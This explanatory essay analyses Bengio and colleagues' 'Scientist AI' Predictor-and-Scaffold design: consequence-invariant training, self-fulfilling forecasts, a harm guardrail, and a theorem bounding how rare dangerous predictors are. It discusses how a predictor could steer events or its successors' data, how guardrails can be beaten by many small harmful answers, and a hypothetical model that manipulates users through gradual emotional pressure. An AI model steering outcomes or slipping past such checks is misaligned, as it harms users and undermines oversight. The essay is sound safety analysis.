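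More shuffles give more protection. In a second example, the positions form a ring and the starting position after deployment is random. Shuffles can then rotate the ring by any amount, so an invariant Predictor can't steer towards any particular position. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist and can be expressed in the queries. They call this question critical but don't analyse it.

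The property also constrains the training process less than it constrains the ideal Predictor. A half-trained Predictor makes asymmetric errors and will almost certainly violate the equation, so Bengio and colleagues require only the training process and the loss to be invariant. Training could still produce a Predictor that steers towards +5 or one that steers towards −5, though the two are equally likely if the starting distribution is also symmetric.

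### Keeping forecasts from changing beliefs

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build such a loss. It has a part for the past and a part for the future:

$$J(Q)=J_{\text{past}}(Q_{\text{past}};D)+J_{\text{future}}\big(Q_{\text{future}};\,\mathrm{sg}(Q_{\text{past}})\big)$$

Q_past contains the Predictor's answers about the dataset and whatever explains it, such as how savers have reacted to bad news. Q_future contains its answers about what will happen, and sg is the stop-gradient. The future part compares forecasts with what the Predictor's explanations imply, so the calculation uses no outcomes from after deployment. The construction assumes that the same causal mechanisms hold in the past and the future.

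Suppose the records show that 30% of savers react to a warning, and the forecast should equal that share. Early in training, the network's forecast is 20%. Without the stop-gradient, if the forecast is held at 20%, the total loss is lowest when the belief about savers is 25%, halfway between the evidence and the forecast. Moving the belief to 25% makes it less accurate about the past but reduces the forecast's measured error. With the stop-gradient, the belief stays at 30% and only the forecast has to change.

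This stop-gradient also protects the beliefs from which the Predictor derives its forecasts, unlike the one in retraining. Bengio and colleagues argue that the construction satisfies the rule about training signals, but say they haven't yet analysed whether it satisfies the formal symmetry.

### The rule and the symmetry can come apart

The informal rule forbids any training signal that depends on downstream effects. The formal property requires symmetry under shuffles. Bengio and colleagues argue that a loss that breaks the rule by favouring one of two equally likely outcomes also breaks the symmetry, but they leave the exact relationship between the rule and the symmetry to future work.

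The random walk shows why the gap may matter. Suppose the developers scored the Predictor by squared loss on the moves that its own forecasts produced, and trained it with the full gradient. The expected loss per move is 0.25 at a forecast of 50% and 0.1875 at 75% or 25%. This loss breaks the informal rule because it rewards the Predictor for making the token's path more predictable. Reflecting the line doesn't change the loss, however, since a token pushed steadily left is as predictable as one pushed steadily right. Another shuffle might expose the problem, and the definition requires invariance under all of them. But a check based only on obvious symmetries would miss the incentive toward certainty that strictly proper losses create.

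Bengio and colleagues write that the requirement on training is hard to test or certify from a system's outputs, because showing a violation requires finding a shuffle that moves the relevant events. Where the past already determines an outcome, no shuffle moves it, so the property places no constraint on predictions of it. A Predictor that answers 50% to every question passes, though it is useless. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose that developers build the property into the loss, so that nobody has to detect it afterwards. Checking for it then means inspecting the training code and how the developers assemble the data.

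### What enters the next dataset

Developers can't use one dataset forever, so Bengio and colleagues allow them to add observations made after deployment, including the effects of earlier answers, to the dataset for the next training run. They argue that this doesn't reward the model for manipulating what people will collect later, because the current run trains on a fixed dataset.

This reply is correct within a single training run. Across runs, the Predictor's answers still shape its successors' data, which might include a bank run that the previous Predictor's forecast encouraged. A successor has an advantage over a recommender whose click model is fitted to readers whom earlier posts had already changed. It can have a record of the forecast the newspaper published, and it is trained to treat published forecasts as causes, so it may be able to work out how much of the bank run the forecast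 caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small, deliberately built cases of this kind to the data.

Selection between runs is harder to rule out. Suppose a company trains several designs every year and keeps the one that best fits the enlarged dataset. The rule permits this, because the measure of fit uses only fixed data. But if last year's winning design made events that it predicts well more likely, this year's data will favour the same design. Selection similarly spread cooperation in Krueger and colleagues' dilemma. Nobody has shown that this would happen with a system like the Predictor. Starting each run from random parameters, as Fornasiere and colleagues plan, would weaken the effect, but design choices would still carry over between runs.

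### Outside code chooses among forecasts that come true

The Predictor can say what each possible forecast would lead to, but something still has to decide which one to publish. Bengio and colleagues give this job to ordinary code around the Predictor, which they call the Scaffold. It looks for a forecast q that the Predictor would still endorse after accounting for its publication:

$$q=Q\big(y\mid x,\ \mathrm{do}(\text{publish }q)\big)$$

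The solutions are the stable points of the earlier forecasting examples. The example of the newspaper and the bank has three, at 10%, 60% and 90%. If there is no solution, the Scaffold picks the forecast with the smallest mismatch, but that mismatch can still be large. It is about one half in the example where the outcome is 1 when the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise.

The two accounts of the design differ on how to choose a forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues (March 2026) suggest that the choice could ignore consequences, for example by taking the forecast that makes the weakest claim about the future. For the bank, that would most naturally be 60%, the closest to an even chance. In their later paper, Bengio and colleagues require explicit criteria that people can audit, and they allow a preference for the forecast with the lower predicted risk of harm, which would be 10%. With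 the same Predictor, the bank would therefore face a 60% chance of a run under the first rule and a 10% chance under the second.

A Scaffold that prefers the lower risk steers the world on purpose. The whole system has a control incentive on the run, because its causal diagram has a path from the Scaffold's choice, through the run, to the criterion the Scaffold applies. Bengio and colleagues accept this, but claim that any agency then sits in code that people can read, while the Predictor's learned weights have none. That is a real gain when the criteria are short and clear, but a smaller one when the code searches over thousands of possible answers, because the search can find an answer whose harm the Predictor has underestimated.

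The Scaffold also contains a guardrail, which uses the Predictor to compare the risk of a designated harm if the Scaffold releases an answer with the risk if it withholds it. LawZero's example is a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the Scaffold withholds it.

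The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p) for a probability p. If the risk of staying silent were 1%, releasing the toxin answer would raise the log-odds by about 3.7. A limit on each answer doesn't limit the total. If the effects added up, fifty answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.1 would take the same 1% risk to about 60%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that many acceptable answers could combine in this way, and treat the safety of the whole sequence as a separate assumption. They also assume that staying silent is the cautious choice, which would be wrong for a question about a patient in an emergency.

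### How rare dangerous predictors are

An honest target doesn't guarantee safe training, because the Predictor goes through many imperfect versions before it gets close to the posterior. If training reached the posterior, and the guarded posterior were safe, the finished system would be safe too. The main theorem is meant to cover every step of training.

It calls a Predictor dangerous if deploying it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the designated harm by more than a chosen limit. The posterior makes this judgement, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count. The theorem groups Predictors into bands with similar loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, and C the most that training can multiply a band's share. Then, at any training step,

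$$\Pr(\text{dangerous})\le C\,R$$

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. The proof is short because the share of dangerous Predictors in each band is at most CR and the overall probability is a weighted average of those shares. The strength of the bound therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and Bengio and colleagues don't prove that either is. If training made every Predictor in a band dangerous, C could be as large as 1/R, and the theorem would establish only that the probability is at most 1.

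They argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For a chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, each over 100 risky turns, the guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the same direction. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, about one Predictor in 10^20,000 would make all of them. In his talk, Bengio makes the same point about Go, where a random player with a 1% chance of making a good move each turn has almost no chance of making a hundred in a row.

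The independence assumption is the weak point. Bengio and colleagues partly concede this, calling the figure illustrative and noting that the theorem doesn't assume independence. Neural networks generalise, so one mistake can cause many. A Predictor that wrongly believed gradual emotional pressure to be harmless might misjudge all 10,000 turns. If 1% of Predictors held that belief, the share would be 1%. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues say that their estimate counts only effectively independent deviations, and that the rarity can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes. They reply that such a belief would conflict with the Predictor's other answers, for instance about paraphrases and contradictions, and so would raise its loss.

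The argument that C is small again relies on consequence-invariance. Training gets no signal about which Predictors are dangerous, so it could favour them only by accident, through something it does respond to, such as accuracy. This is plausible for a harm that requires a long, specific plan, but less reassuring for a harm that follows from a common simplification, which ordinary training might favour because it is useful.

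### Criticism and tests

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that the proposal doesn't address what would follow from its success and would run into the same failures as agentic AI. The essay also doubts that a system could predict the world without being able to model itself. The 2026 design no longer depends on that assumption, since the Predictor has to forecast the effects of its own answers.

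A deeper objection is that accurate prediction may itself produce an agent. *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits past data is likely to be one that chooses outputs for their effects, because such models are general. The counterargument is that developers normally fit a model to past observations and extrapolate, which is different from giving a prediction task to an existing agent. Bengio and colleagues reply that their theorem holds whether a bad answer comes from a hidden planner or an ordinary error, because causing the harm still takes many coordinated deviations from the posterior. This reply depends on the claim that such deviations are rare.

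Other critics accept that training further removed from outcomes produces less agency for the same amount of computing, but doubt that the comparison is fair. If a system trained this way needs much more computing to reach a required level of ability, the extra training might bring back some of the agency. No one has measured the net effect. Bengio and colleagues address a related worry, that systems that can't act will lose out to those that can, by letting the Scaffold run searches and use tools. Their argument wouldn't cover a Predictor trained on the results of its own actions.

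Bengio and colleagues report no experiments, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the work as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee". Researchers could test the theorem's claim that dangerous Predictors are rare by training many Predictors from different random starts, grouping them into narrow bands by loss, and searching each band for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim. Finding none would be weaker evidence, because a search can miss dangers it wasn't designed to detect, and Bengio and colleagues say that such tests can't certify safety on their own. Fornasiere and colleagues add that researchers don't yet know how to make the Predictor judge accurately what would happen if it gave a different answer. Errors in those judgments would lead the Scaffold to publish forecasts that don't come true, even if training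 had removed every incentive to influence the world.
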